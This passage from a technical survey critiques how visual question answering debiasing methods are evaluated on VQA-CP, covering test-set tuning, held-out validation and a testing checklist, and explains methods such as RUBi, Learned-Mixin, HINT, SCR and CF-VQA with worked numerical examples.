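Top-answer masking no longer helps. The remaining gains are between 1.4 and 4.7 points, far below the 12 to 17 points that RandImg gained on the full test set. The most convincing results in the comparison are those of Actively Seeking and Gradient Supervision, which improved on both sets, and Unshuffling, which gained 4.7 points on one set and lost 0.8 on the other.

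The paper seems generous in taking RandImg's small held-out loss at moderate weights as a sign of better generalization, because at λ = 4 the model gained 2.0 points on the test and lost 2.3 on held-out questions. UpDn also gained 2.0 test points on the "other" questions (from 43.95 to 45.96) when the yes/no and number questions were left out of training. A method that trains only on "other" questions therefore needs a baseline trained the same way. Without one, half of a reported gain may not come from debiasing.

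### A checklist

The recommendations of *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* amount to a procedure that a tester can follow with the existing dataset.

1. Before training, set aside 8,000 random questions from the VQA-CP training set. *Actively Seeking and Learning from Live Data* (2019) had already held out the same number, so the scores are roughly comparable. At an accuracy of about 60%, the sampling error on 8,000 questions is about half a point, and a difference of that size means little.
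2. Train the model once. Score that same model, with the same settings, on the held-out questions and on the VQA-CP test set. A score on VQA v2 after retraining may be useful for comparison with older models, but it says nothing about the cost of debiasing.
3. Report yes/no, number and other questions separately, and judge the method mainly by the other questions.
4. Tune the baseline with as much care as the new method.
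5. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report the average, especially when the gain is small.
6. Show where the gain comes from. If a method has a strength setting like λ, plot both scores against it. A real effect should grow and shrink with the setting.

Published scores for plain UpDn on the VQA-CP v2 test set show why the fourth step matters. *Robust Visual Question Answering*, a survey by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), gives 37.81% in one table and 38.04% in another. Si and colleagues measured 41.57%, averaged over four seeds. Comparing a new method with either of the survey's scores instead of Si and colleagues' would add more than three points to its reported improvement.

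Additional training data also needs a check. Some methods use records of where people looked in an image to answer a question. These records cover only some of the training questions, and *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* found that the answers to those questions are distributed more like the test answers than the full set of training answers is. Nobody had yet measured how much of those methods' gain comes from this accidental similarity.

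### Tuning when the test distribution must stay unknown

The checklist doesn't cover how to choose λ. In the experiment, among the models trained only on the other questions, the score on held-out training questions was highest at λ = 0, so a tester who selects on that score will always turn the debiasing off. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same problem in image classification, where a misleading pattern that also occurs in the validation data favors the models that exploit it.

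Grand and Belinkov ran into this problem a year before the critique. They held out 10% of the VQA-CP training questions and used them only to decide when to stop training, since a falling score on them means the model has begun to memorize individual examples. The set was useless for choosing the strength of their method, because their ordinary model scored 67.76% on it and the best debiased one 56.90%. They considered taking a second validation set from the test questions, but this would have revealed the new priors and made their results incomparable with earlier ones, so they tuned on the test set, as others did.

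They asked for a new version of VQA-CP with three or more parts, each with a moderate but different ratio of "yes" to "no". Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who introduced the adversarial method in 2018, had said that no such version existed because, with only two possible answers, it is hard to make the shares differ across more than two sets. But the training set could have 80% "no", the validation set 50% and the test set 20%. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) did something similar with medical data, giving its validation set a misleading pattern of intermediate strength. Even so, any shifted validation set, including the one that *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020) supplies with GQA-OOD, reveals the direction of the shift, which is most of the information required for the inverted program.

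Si and colleagues, who want researchers to tune only on ordinary data, measured how much the choice of tuning data matters. They trained UpDn with and without SSL, a 2020 method that trains on mismatched images and questions, and selected the final model in three ways. They averaged the scores over nine OOD test sets and four seeds.

| Data used to select the model | UpDn | UpDn with SSL | Effect of SSL |
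|---|---|---|---|
| OOD test sets | 47.08 | 47.32 | +0.24 |
| OOD validation sets | 46.96 | 47.22 | +0.26 |
| In-distribution validation set | 46.80 | 45.62 | −1.18 |

SSL helps only if the tester is allowed to look at shifted data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, a 2023 paper on models that must work on data from new sources, measures possible leakage by the difference in score between selecting a model on the test set and selecting it on in-distribution data. That difference is 0.28 points for UpDn and 1.70 with SSL. The paper also recommends using several test sets instead of one, because it is harder to fit a model to all of them.

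However, keeping only the models with the best in-distribution accuracy can discard the most robust ones before the OOD test, a real danger on a split as extreme as VQA-CP. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) trained simple classifiers on top of a fixed image network, using a dataset of tissue images. They varied the random seed and the number of epochs, and in another series they also encouraged the classifiers to rely on different features. In many cases in-distribution accuracy rose while OOD accuracy fell. They found the same pattern, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. Their explanation is that a misleading feature helps on data where it goes together with the right answer and hurts where it doesn't, so a model that uses it less scores lower in-distribution.

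The disagreement is partly about what the score should measure. Choosing a method's settings on the test set shows the best it could do if someone told the user how to set it, while choosing them on in-distribution data shows what a user without that information would get. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) concluded that a method without its own rule for choosing settings is incomplete, and that researchers must label any result selected on test data as an "oracle" result. The clinical study reports that most of the gains on one popular test of this kind, a set of digits with misleading colors, disappear when settings are not chosen on test data.

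A tester can therefore fix a rule before seeing any test score, such as taking the largest λ that lowers accuracy on the held-out questions by no more than three points. For RandImg on "other" questions, this rule picks λ = 6, which scored 47.52% on the test, against 45.96% for UpDn and 47.95% at the best λ. The three-point limit is arbitrary, but it doesn't depend on the test answers, and a reader can see exactly how much held-out accuracy was given up for robustness.

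### Whether later papers followed the advice

Adoption has been uneven. *X-GGM* (2021), a graph-based debiasing method, cites the critique and holds out 40,000 training questions to measure in-distribution accuracy, which removes the need for retraining. But it also takes 40,000 questions from the test set for model selection, so its tuning still uses the test priors.

Si and colleagues' benchmark, VQA-VS, includes in-distribution validation and test sets, so a tester can score a single trained model on both ordinary and shifted data. They also reviewed 16 debiasing methods, most of them published in 2019 or later, and found all three faults in 12, including Niu and colleagues' CF-VQA. Only Unshuffling avoided both test-set selection and retraining. Yet when Si and colleagues scored models on VQA-CP for comparison, they too selected on its test set, because they had nothing else to select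 on.

Ma and colleagues warn in their survey that the missing validation set leads researchers to tune on the test set. But the survey's main table ranks methods by the harmonic mean of the VQA-CP test score and the VQA v2 score after retraining, which rewards the inversion. RandImg, listed as an ordinary method, has a mean of 56.29 with λ = 12, above RUBi (53.22) and several other methods that were proposed as serious solutions. With λ = 5, its mean would be 54.89. If the held-out scores replace the retrained ones, the means are 54.80 for λ = 12 and 54.92 for λ = 5, so λ = 12 no longer has an advantage.

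*Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) still uses the old format. Its model, IOG-VQA, scores 60.23% on the VQA-CP v2 test, against 39.94% for UpDn. The main tables pair this with a separate score from retraining on VQA v2 (63.93%, against 63.48% for UpDn) and list RandImg among the competitors. The paper concludes that debiasing does not compromise the model's performance on ordinary data. The retrained score cannot support that conclusion, because RandImg also looks almost harmless by this measure.

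Accuracy by answer category is more informative than overall accuracy. IOG-VQA raised yes/no accuracy from 42.46% to 89.14% and accuracy on "other" questions from 45.09% to 50.43%. "Other" questions make up about 56% of the test, so they account for roughly 3 of the 20 points gained overall. The rest comes from yes/no and number questions, where a program that doesn't use the image scores 83% and 49% respectively.

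## Weakening the question's influence during training

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried several methods to make a VQA model depend less on the question during training. Researchers who propose causal methods usually use these as baselines, and Niu and colleagues later interpreted one of the baselines, RUBi, in causal terms.

### Separate modules for the image and the kind of answer

Agrawal and colleagues introduced the model GVQA (Grounded Visual Question Answering) together with VQA-CP. GVQA divides the task between modules. For "What color is the dog?", one module finds the dog and lists the concepts it recognizes there, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Another module predicts from the question what kind of answer fits, in this case a color. A last module combines the two and returns "black".

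A simple rule deletes the question type, such as "What color is the", before the question reaches the module that handles the image, so the module cannot learn that "white" often follows those words. For yes/no questions, another rule picks out the concept to check, such as "green" in "Is the cone green?", and a verifier determines whether the image module recognized it.

GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, against 24.96% for SAN, the model it builds on. Almost all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.35% to 57.99%, while accuracy on "other" questions rose by 0.40 points. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the rule for yes/no questions with a trained recurrent network, yes/no accuracy on VQA-CP v1 fell from 64.72% to 35.96%, about the level of SAN. The benefit therefore depended on not giving a trainable network the full wording of those questions.

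GVQA scored lower than SAN on VQA v2 (48.24% against 52.02%). Its modules also need training in stages, and its design can't simply be added to another model. Later methods are add-ons for existing models.

### Training against a question-only network

In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018), Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee added a small question-only network to an ordinary VQA model during training.

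1. The model encodes the question as a vector *q* and answers from *q* and the image, as usual.
2. The question-only network predicts the answer from *q* alone. Its error updates its own weights and nothing else.
3. The same error flows back into the question encoder with its sign reversed, so the encoder changes *q* in whatever way makes the question-only network worse.

The VQA model therefore minimizes

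*L*<sub>VQA</sub> − λ<sub>Q</sub> *L*<sub>QA</sub>

where *L*<sub>VQA</sub> is its own error, *L*<sub>QA</sub> is the error of the question-only network, and λ<sub>Q</sub> sets the strength of the penalty. If λ<sub>Q</sub> is too large, the encoder removes even the information that a "What color" question needs a color as its answer.

To soften this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues added a second term. They reasoned that "blue" is a fair first guess for the color of the sky, as long as the guess changes with the picture. The new term rewards the full model for having lower entropy in its answers than the question-only network. If the question-only network gives two answers 50% each and the full model gives them 90% and 10%, the entropies are 0.693 and 0.325, a difference of 0.368. The term therefore rewards a model for being more confident with the image than without it, whether or not the answer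 is right. A network could easily satisfy the term by becoming overconfident, so they used it to update only the question encoder.

With both terms, SAN rose from 24.96% to 33.29% on VQA-CP v2. UpDn gained much less, from 39.74% to 41.17%, because a 23-point rise in yes/no accuracy was largely offset by a fall of almost 11 points on "other" questions. That fall is consistent with the penalty removing useful information along with the prior. In one example from Grand and Belinkov, their adversarially trained model answered "beach" to a question that called for an animal. In another, it had trouble with the color of mustard, for which the prior is correct.

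### Masking the scores: RUBi

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, kept a question-only branch but left the question vector intact. Their branch changes how much the model learns from each example. It turns the question into a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for every candidate answer, and multiplies the model's scores by it:

*f*<sub>QM</sub>(*v*, *q*) = *f*(*v*, *q*) ∘ σ(*n*(*q*))

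Here *f*(*v*, *q*) are the ordinary scores, *n* is the branch's network, and the sigmoid function σ maps its outputs to the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the sum of two errors, one for the masked scores and one for the branch's own answer. The second error updates only the branch. After training, the tester removes the branch and uses *f* alone.

Cadene and colleagues illustrate the effect with the question "What color is the banana?" The mask is high for "yellow" and low for "green" and "white". If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.80 to 0.94 and the loss drops from 0.22 to 0.06, so the model learns little from the example. If the banana is green, the mask lowers the probability of "green" from 0.5 to 0.3 and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, so the model learns more from the example than it would in ordinary training.

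RUBi's benefit varies a good deal with the model it is attached to. On VQA-CP v2, it raised Cadene and colleagues' base model from 38.46% to 47.11%, averaged over five seeds, and UpDn from 39.74% to 44.23%. Li and colleagues' 2025 model scored 30.77% overall with the RUBi loss and 13.84% on "other" questions.

Part of the gain requires no question-only branch. Cadene and colleagues also trained their base model on a resampled dataset in which every answer within a question type was equally common, and it scored 42.11%. RUBi barely changed where models attended. Cadene and colleagues tested this by comparing the attention of models trained on VQA v1 with records of the image regions that people needed to see. With RUBi, the rank correlation between the two went from 0.431 to 0.443 for their base model and from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn, compared with 0.623 between people.

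### Multiplying probabilities: the product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, worked with probabilities, which makes it easier to calculate what the model learns. First they train a bias-only model that captures the shortcut. For VQA-CP it sees nothing but the question type. Then they freeze it and train the main model as half of a pair. If *p* is the main model's probability for each answer and *b* is the bias-only model's, the pair predicts

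*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*)

which means multiplying the two probabilities for each answer and rescaling the products to add up to one. The training error comes from *p̂*, but only the main model changes. At test time the main model answers alone.

If a question type has two possible answers, "no" and "yes", and 90% of its training answers are "no", the bias-only model predicts *b* = (0.9, 0.1). At the start of training, the main model gives both answers equal probability, so *p* = (0.5, 0.5). The products are 0.45 and 0.05, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives *p̂* = (0.9, 0.1).

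With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient raises the correct answer's score with a strength of one minus that answer's predicted probability. In ordinary training, this strength is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for every example. In the pair, it is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for an example whose answer is "no" and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for one whose answer is "yes".

Over 100 such questions, ordinary training pushes toward "no" with a total strength of 90 × 0.5 = 45 and toward "yes" with 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the model soon learns to answer "no". In the pair, the totals are 90 × 0.1 = 9 and 10 × 0.9 = 9, which cancel, so the wording no longer pushes the main model toward either answer. The main model can still reduce the error by finding image features that separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases.

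Multiplying the probabilities is correct if the shortcut feature and the rest of the example are independent once the answer is known, and if the result is divided by each answer's overall frequency. Clark and colleagues drop the division for VQA because they want to remove those frequencies anyway. The independence assumption is a bigger problem, and the product of experts barely helped on VQA-CP v2, scoring 39.93% against 39.18% for plain UpDn.

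Clark and colleagues reproduced the likely fault in artificial data. They took a task with three possible labels and added one token that usually indicated the label and a second that showed whether the first was reliable. The bias-only model could see only the first token. When the second token marked the first as unreliable, the main model learned to lower the probability of the label that the bias-only model would favor, to offset the error in their combined prediction. Used alone, the main model gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

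### Learned-Mixin and its entropy penalty

Their remedy, Learned-Mixin, lets the pair decide for each example how much weight the bias deserves:

*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) log *b*)

The weight *g*(*x*) comes from the main model's last hidden layer and cannot be negative. With *g* = 1 the formula reduces to the product of experts, and with *g* = 0 the bias has no effect. In the artificial data, *g* fell to zero whenever the first token was unreliable, and the overcompensation disappeared. On VQA-CP v2, Learned-Mixin scored 48.69%.

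The new freedom has a cost, because the main model can learn the prior itself and set *g* to zero, which brings back ordinary training. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

*R* = *w* · *H*(softmax(*g*(*x*) log *b*))

*H* is the entropy. A large *g* makes the bias component more lopsided, which lowers its entropy and therefore the penalty. Clark and colleagues set the strength *w* to 0.36 for VQA-CP and say that they chose it by the test score. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 52.05%.

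The two-answer example shows where the extra points may come from. Suppose the image gives no information about the answer. The pair then does best by predicting the training shares, 90% "no" and 10% "yes", and it can do this with many values of *g* as long as the main model compensates.

| *g* | Share of "no" in the bias component | Share of "no" the main model must give | Entropy of the bias component |
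|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

All three rows fit the training data equally well, so the penalty favors the last one. In that row, the main model, used alone, answers "no" 10% of the time and "yes" 90% of the time, exactly the same shares as the blind program that inverts the training counts.

Real models also learn from the image, so the inversion need not be this complete. But the weights that Clark and colleagues measured are large enough to cause it. They show eight training questions, and *g* is above 1 for two of them without the penalty and for seven with it. For "What color is the door?", with the answer "white", *g* is 0.87 without the penalty and 4.32 with it.

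The bias-only model also uses the same 65 question types that Agrawal and colleagues used to build the split. Clark and colleagues found that such a match helped in a text task where the test adds misleading sentences to a passage. A bias-only model fitted more closely to how the test was built gave a score of 51.84, against 48.30 for a more general one.

*AdaVQA* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2021) uses the same statistics without a second model. During training, its loss lowers each answer's score, and lowers it more the rarer the answer is for its question type, so the model has to learn to score rare answers higher. Like the bias term in the product of experts, this penalty leaves the model with a weaker version of the training prior, or a reversed one. Guo, Nie and colleagues report an average gain of 15 points on the VQA-CP datasets.

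### Where the points come from

The next table gives accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set, as reported by Agrawal, Cadene and Li and their colleagues. Li and colleagues report 52.45% for Learned-Mixin with the penalty, slightly above the original 52.05%. Their figure of 33.44% for its number questions does not fit its other three scores, which imply about 44% given the mix of questions in the test set.

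| Model | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 24.96 | 38.35 | 11.14 | 21.74 |
| GVQA | 31.30 | 57.99 | 13.68 | 22.14 |
| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 |
| UpDn, adversarial | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 |
| UpDn, RUBi | 44.23 | 67.05 | 17.48 | 39.61 |
| UpDn, Learned-Mixin with penalty | 52.45 | 69.81 | about 44 | 45.54 |
| Cadene and colleagues' base model | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 |
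| The same with RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 |

Every method gained about 20 to 28 points on yes/no questions, but none gained even half a point on the "other" questions. Adversarial training and RUBi lowered UpDn's accuracy on the "other" questions by 11 and 6 points. Guessing rarely works on those questions, so the table contains little evidence that any of these methods taught a model to use the image better.

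VQA v2, on which researchers trained a second copy of each model, gives some idea of the cost.

| Model, trained on VQA v2 | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 63.48 | 81.18 | 42.14 | 55.66 |
| UpDn, adversarial | 62.75 | 79.84 | 42.35 | 55.16 |
| UpDn, Learned-Mixin with penalty | 56.35 | 65.06 | 37.63 | 54.69 |
| Cadene and colleagues' base model | 63.10 | – | – | – |
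| The same with RUBi | 61.16 | – | – | – |

Adversarial training lost 0.73 points here. In the other two versions that Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested, the losses were 0.05 and 2.95 points. RUBi lost 1.94. (Li and colleagues list RUBi's 61.16% as an UpDn result, but it belongs to Cadene and colleagues' own base model, so the loss should be measured from 63.10%.)

Learned-Mixin with the penalty fell 7.13 points to 56.35%. Its accuracy dropped by only one point on "other" questions but by 16 points on yes/no questions, to 65.06%. The blind program that guesses in proportion to the training answers scored 65.55% on yes/no questions after it was also retrained on VQA v2. A method that helps a model use the image should not reduce its yes/no accuracy from 81% to the level of blind guessing. The loss on held-out questions from VQA-CP is probably larger, because the priors there are stronger.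 These results don't measure how the methods perform on answers that are rare for natural reasons.

### Steering attention to the regions people marked

HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) and SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning), both from 2019, use human annotations to try to strengthen the image's influence directly. HINT uses maps of the regions people needed to see to answer a question, which exist for about 9% of VQA-CP v2. SCR worked best with regions inferred from the explanations people wrote for their answers.

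HINT and SCR both start from a trained UpDn and measure an answer's sensitivity to an image region, meaning how much the answer's probability changes when the region's features change slightly. HINT penalizes the model if its ranking of regions by sensitivity differs from people's ranking by importance. SCR penalizes the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or if the region that most affects the correct answer affects a wrong answer even more. On VQA-CP v2, the published scores were 46.7% for HINT, about 7 points above UpDn, and 49.5% for SCR, 9 to 10 points above it.

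Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the gain came from looking at the right regions. They retrained both methods with three kinds of wrong annotation. First, they reversed people's importance scores, so that the model learned to attend to the regions people had found irrelevant. Second, they gave every region a random score that stayed fixed during training. Third, they drew new random scores every epoch. The table shows averages over five runs. UpDn without either method scored 40.1% on the test set and 84.0% on its training data.

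| Regions that the training favored | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, as marked by people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, new in every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

The test scores within each method differ by at most 0.2 points. The differences between versions were not statistically significant (the smallest *p*-value was 0.3), although each version differed clearly from UpDn. The versions also tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. HINT with the correct regions agreed in this way with the three versions that used wrong regions on 90–92% of the test questions, and with UpDn on 84%.

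The annotations had some effect on what the models relied on. HINT with the correct regions had the highest correlation with people's maps, 0.102 against 0.011 for UpDn. Even so, for 70% of its correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the region that most influenced the answer was not among the three that mattered most to people.

On "other" questions, which are hard to guess, SCR scored 48.0% with the correct regions and 45.1% with random ones. UpDn scored 47.2%, so the correct regions added at most 0.8 points over UpDn. SCR with random regions made up for its lower score on yes/no questions, where it scored 74.7%, compared with 70.3% with the correct regions.

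Shrestha and colleagues then removed the regions altogether. Their regularizer adds a term that asks the model to give every answer a score of zero, including the correct one:

*L* = BCE(*P*, *A*) + λ BCE(*P*, 0)

*P* are the model's scores, *A* are the annotators' answers, and BCE is again binary cross-entropy. They applied it while continuing to train UpDn on different amounts of data.

| Data used for the regularizer | VQA-CP v2 test | VQA-CP v2 training | VQA v2 |
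|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| A fixed 1% of the training set | 48.9 | 78.0 | 62.6 |
| A new 1% in every epoch | 48.5 | 77.6 | 62.6 |
| The whole training set | 48.2 | 75.7 | 62.4 |

The regularizer uses no information about any image, but it raised the test score as much as HINT and SCR did. It also lowered accuracy on VQA v2 by less than those two methods, which fell to 61.3%. Like RandImg, it raises the test score mainly through yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 69.8% with the fixed 1%. A gain of this size doesn't require the questions with human annotations, whose answers might happen to be more like those of the test set.

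It is less clear why the regularizer works. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when every score is half of what it would otherwise be. Halving the scores leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so any benefit must arise before training reaches that point. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the methods make the model forget the training priors, citing a fall in training accuracy of 6 to 14 points. They argue that a model that used the image would do well on both the training and test data.

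The fall in training accuracy is weaker evidence than the random-region result. On VQA-CP the prior is right for most training questions, so even a model that correctly stopped relying on it would lose some training accuracy. The random-region control avoids this problem, because replacing the content of the annotations with noise should have removed the gain if that content were responsible for it.

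### Does better testing rescue these methods?

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, replied that researchers had tested such methods under conditions in which the methods could not work. The object detector that supplies UpDn's regions makes mistakes, and if it has labeled a cow as a horse, training the model to rely on that region teaches it nothing useful. On GQA, a dataset with detailed descriptions of every image, Reich and Schultz found that only 30% of the training questions came with all the information needed to answer them.

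The usual way of choosing relevant regions adds further errors because it counts any region that overlaps the right place. It marked an average of 5.4 regions per question as relevant, but only 2.6 remained when Reich and Schultz also required the region's content to be right.

They corrected both faults by replacing the detector's numerical features with the names, attributes and positions of objects, and by adding any relevant information that was missing from the training questions. They tested on a subset of questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. On a split of GQA with changed answers, plain UpDn, with no method for steering its attention, rose from 55.92% to 62.54% on this subset when it trained on the corrected features.

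The next table shows what the methods added on the same subset when all of them used corrected features. LXMERT is a larger, pretrained transformer model. VisFIS is a 2022 method that combines several objectives of this kind with training on edited sets of regions. The columns compare regions chosen only by position with regions whose content Reich and Schultz also checked.

| Method | UpDn, position only | UpDn, content checked | LXMERT, position only | LXMERT, content checked |
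|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.54 | 62.54 | 69.90 | 69.90 |
| HINT | 63.43 | 64.17 | 67.53 | 67.66 |
| SCR | 63.92 | 64.34 | 70.00 | 70.00 |
| VisFIS | 66.40 | 68.84 | 68.47 | 72.73 |

Reich and Schultz did not repeat the random-region control under these conditions, so they did not directly test whether the gains come only from a general regularizing effect. The closest substitute is the comparison between the columns, where more accurate regions improve VisFIS by 2.4 points with UpDn and 4.3 with LXMERT. A general regularizing effect alone should not produce this improvement, which suggests that correct annotations can matter when the input contains the right information.

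The case is much weaker for HINT and SCR, the two methods that Shrestha and colleagues tested. With UpDn, more accurate regions added 0.7 points to HINT and 0.4 to SCR, but the variation between training runs was not reported. With LXMERT, they made no difference to SCR, and the model scored lower with HINT than without it.

The reply also doesn't explain the original gains on VQA-CP v2. When Reich and Schultz moved to questions from the VQA dataset that have human attention maps, they found no consistent benefit. On the shifted test set, UpDn scored 24.4% with the ordinary features, and individual runs differed from that average by up to 2.2 points. HINT and SCR scored between 25.3% and 26.3%, with or without the corrections. Reich and Schultz attribute this to sparse image descriptions and to questions that depend more on common sense, and they recommend GQA for such tests. That may be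 right, but it means their evidence comes from a different dataset with a different kind of question.

A second paper by Reich and Schultz, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), measured how often models answer correctly without relying on the relevant image regions, using about 15,000 VQA-CP v2 test questions with human annotations. UpDn answered 14.16% of the questions correctly while relying on the relevant regions and 36.15% correctly without relying on them, so about 72% of its correct answers came without the evidence that people used. For LXMERT the share was about 78%. On a test that required looking at the image, the share should be close to zero. A higher score on VQA-CP v2 is therefore poor evidence that a method has improved a model's use of the image, whether or not the method was designed for that purpose.

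### A 2025 method on the same split

IOG-VQA, which Li and colleagues scored at 60.23% on VQA-CP v2 in 2025, also trains a bias model alongside the main one. A generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial features and another is trained to tell them from real ones, supplies distorted inputs. Two "teacher" models, one for the image and one for the question, also guide the training, and a weighted loss makes rare answers count more. RUBi and Learned-Mixin discard the bias model after training, but IOG-VQA keeps it and gives it 30% of the weight in the final answer.

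With the weighted loss alone, without the adversarial network or the teachers, Li and colleagues' model scored 56.41% overall and 88.38% on yes/no questions. The other parts added 3.8 points, mainly on number questions. The weighted loss alone therefore produced most of the 20-point gain over UpDn. This loss favors rare answers, and the answers that were rare in training are common in the test set.

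Li and colleagues also removed parts of the model. Yes/no accuracy fell to 44.58% without the question module but was still 78.53% without the visual module. This suggests that the yes/no gain hardly depends on the image, although the second result is questionable. They describe that version as having no visual input, yet it scored 49.28% on "other" questions, where the blind network of 2018 scored 7.11%. Either the image reached the model in some form or the figure is wrong. The version's reported overall score of 46.67% is also inconsistent with its category scores, which imply about 54%.

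Li and colleagues report in-distribution scores of 63.93% on VQA v2 and 54.64% on VQA v1. These scores presumably come from retraining, like those of the other methods in the same table, although Li and colleagues do not name the training data. They held out no part of the VQA-CP training set, so neither score shows how the model that reached 60.23% performs on questions with the priors it was trained on.

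They also chose the loss weights and the bias model's 30% share by comparing scores on the VQA-CP test sets. Across the loss weights they report, the VQA-CP v2 score varies by 1.7 points, from 58.52% to 60.23%. The next-best method in its group, CVIV, scored 60.08%, which is 0.15 points below the top of that range.

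## Subtracting the question's direct effect on the answer

RUBi and Learned-Mixin train a question-only branch and discard it before testing. CF-VQA (Niu et al., 2021) keeps the branch and uses it to correct each answer. The model scores every candidate answer twice, first from the question and image together and then from the question alone, and subtracts the second score from the first. Niu et al. derive this subtraction from the theory of causal effects. Later methods for large pretrained models subtract image-free scores in a similar way.

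### Total, direct and indirect effects

In Niu and colleagues' causal graph, the question affects the answer directly and also through the combined knowledge K. K is a mediator, meaning a variable that passes on the effect of another variable.

A drug, for example, may improve a patient's health directly and also by lowering blood pressure, which is then the mediator *M*. Let *x* stand for taking the drug and *x*\* for not taking it. *M*<sub>x</sub> is the blood pressure with the drug and *M*<sub>x\*</sub> the blood pressure without it. The outcome *Y*<sub>x,M<sub>x\*</sub></sub> describes a patient who takes the drug while blood pressure stays where it would have been without it. Nobody can observe such a patient, so this outcome is counterfactual. The theory defines three effects:

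- total effect: TE = *Y*<sub>x,M<sub>x</sub></sub> − *Y*<sub>x\*,M<sub>x\*</sub></sub>
- natural direct effect: NDE = *Y*<sub>x,M<sub>x\*</sub></sub> − *Y*<sub>x\*,M<sub>x\*</sub></sub>
- total indirect effect: TIE = TE − NDE = *Y*<sub>x,M<sub>x</sub></sub> − *Y*<sub>x,M<sub>x\*</sub></sub>

If a drug adds 10 points to a health score, but would add only 4 with blood pressure held at its untreated level, its total effect is 10 points, its direct effect is 4, and its indirect effect through blood pressure is 6.

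For VQA, the outcome is the score *Z* of one candidate answer, and the "treatment" is that the model receives the question *q* and the image *v*. An asterisk marks a missing input. The effects become

TE = *Z*<sub>q,v,k</sub> − *Z*<sub>q\*,v\*,k\*</sub>

NDE = *Z*<sub>q,v\*,k\*</sub> − *Z*<sub>q\*,v\*,k\*</sub>

TIE = *Z*<sub>q,v,k</sub> − *Z*<sub>q,v\*,k\*</sub>

The direct effect is what the question contributes when the image and the combined knowledge are both missing. An ordinary model returns the answer with the highest *Z*<sub>q,v,k</sub>, while CF-VQA returns the one with the highest TIE.

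### Three branches, two ways to combine them, and a constant

The network has three branches, and each gives every candidate answer a score. A question-only branch produces *z*<sub>q</sub>, an image-only branch produces *z*<sub>v</sub>, and an ordinary VQA model such as UpDn produces the combined score *z*<sub>k</sub>. Niu and colleagues tried two functions for fusing the three. The simpler one is SUM:

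*h* = log σ(*z*<sub>q</sub> + *z*<sub>v</sub> + *z*<sub>k</sub>)

The other is HM, for "harmonic":

*h* = log( *P* / (1 + *P*) ), with *P* = σ(*z*<sub>q</sub>) · σ(*z*<sub>v</sub>) · σ(*z*<sub>k</sub>)

A neural network cannot process a missing input, so a constant *c* stands in for the score of any branch that lacks one. It has the same value for every answer. Niu and colleagues reason that a person who knew nothing about the question would guess at random. With SUM, the model therefore ranks answers by

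TIE = log σ(*z*<sub>q</sub> + *z*<sub>v</sub> + *z*<sub>k</sub>) − log σ(*z*<sub>q</sub> + 2*c*)

Training minimizes the sum of three cross-entropy losses, one each for the fused, question-only and image-only scores. The main model's combined score has no loss of its own, so that model learns only what improves the fused prediction. A separate loss term adjusts only *c*.

### Green bananas, worked through

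Suppose a photograph shows green bananas and the question asks for their color. The example omits the image-only branch and sets *c* = 0 to keep the arithmetic short. The question-only branch favors "yellow" and the combined branch favors "green".

| | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Question score *z*<sub>q</sub> | 3 | 0 |
| Combined score *z*<sub>k</sub> | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ordinary score, log σ(*z*<sub>q</sub> + *z*<sub>k</sub>) | −0.030 | −0.127 |
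| Score without the image, log σ(*z*<sub>q</sub> + *c*) | −0.049 | −0.693 |
| Difference (TIE) | 0.019 | 0.566 |

"Yellow" has the highest ordinary score, but "green" has the highest score after the subtraction. With every input missing, each answer would score log σ(0) = −0.693. The total effect for "yellow" is therefore 0.663, and 0.645 of it is the direct effect of the question. For "green" the direct effect is zero, so the subtraction leaves its total effect of 0.566 unchanged.

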